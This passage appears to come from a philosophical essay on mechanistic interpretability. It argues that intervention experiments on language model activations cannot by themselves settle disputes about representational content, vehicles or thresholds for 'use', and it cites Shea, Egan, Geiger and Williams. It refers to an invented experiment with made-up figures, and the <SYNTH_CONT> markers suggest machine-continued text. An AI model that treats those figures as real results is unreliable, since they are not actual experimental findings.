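Even if later experiments removed every doubt about these figures, Shea and Egan would still disagree about whether the content is part of the explanation or only helps people state it. They expect the same answers from the same tests, so an answer of 418 would not favor either view.

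Experiments also can't determine whether history matters to content. Running the directed edit on earlier checkpoints could show whether Shea's and Millikan's conditions hold, but it wouldn't persuade someone who thinks only the model's present organisation counts.

Interventions may also fail to settle whether the vehicle is the written word or the activations behind it. If swapping the activations behind "340" has exactly the same effect as changing the word, people who disagree about which one is the representation may have nothing left to test.

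More data about the network wouldn't help with these disputes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, who develop a mathematical theory of causal explanation for neural networks, point out that in one sense researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model. They lack the right kind of explanation, and people can disagree about which kind that is. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that philosophers should be lasting partners in mechanistic interpretability research, partly to clarify its concepts.

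Some disagreements are about how large an effect must be to count as use, and researchers can state their thresholds before they start. Merin counted a value as used if swapping it changed the answer at least 10 percentage points more often than a random swap did, with a confidence interval above zero. If the upper end of the interval was below 2 points, the value counted as unused. All other results were unclear. Another researcher could reasonably choose 5 or 20 points instead of 10. The 62 predicted answers in the invented experiment would pass all three thresholds, but a line that changed the answer in 7 problems out of 100 could pass only the 5-point one.
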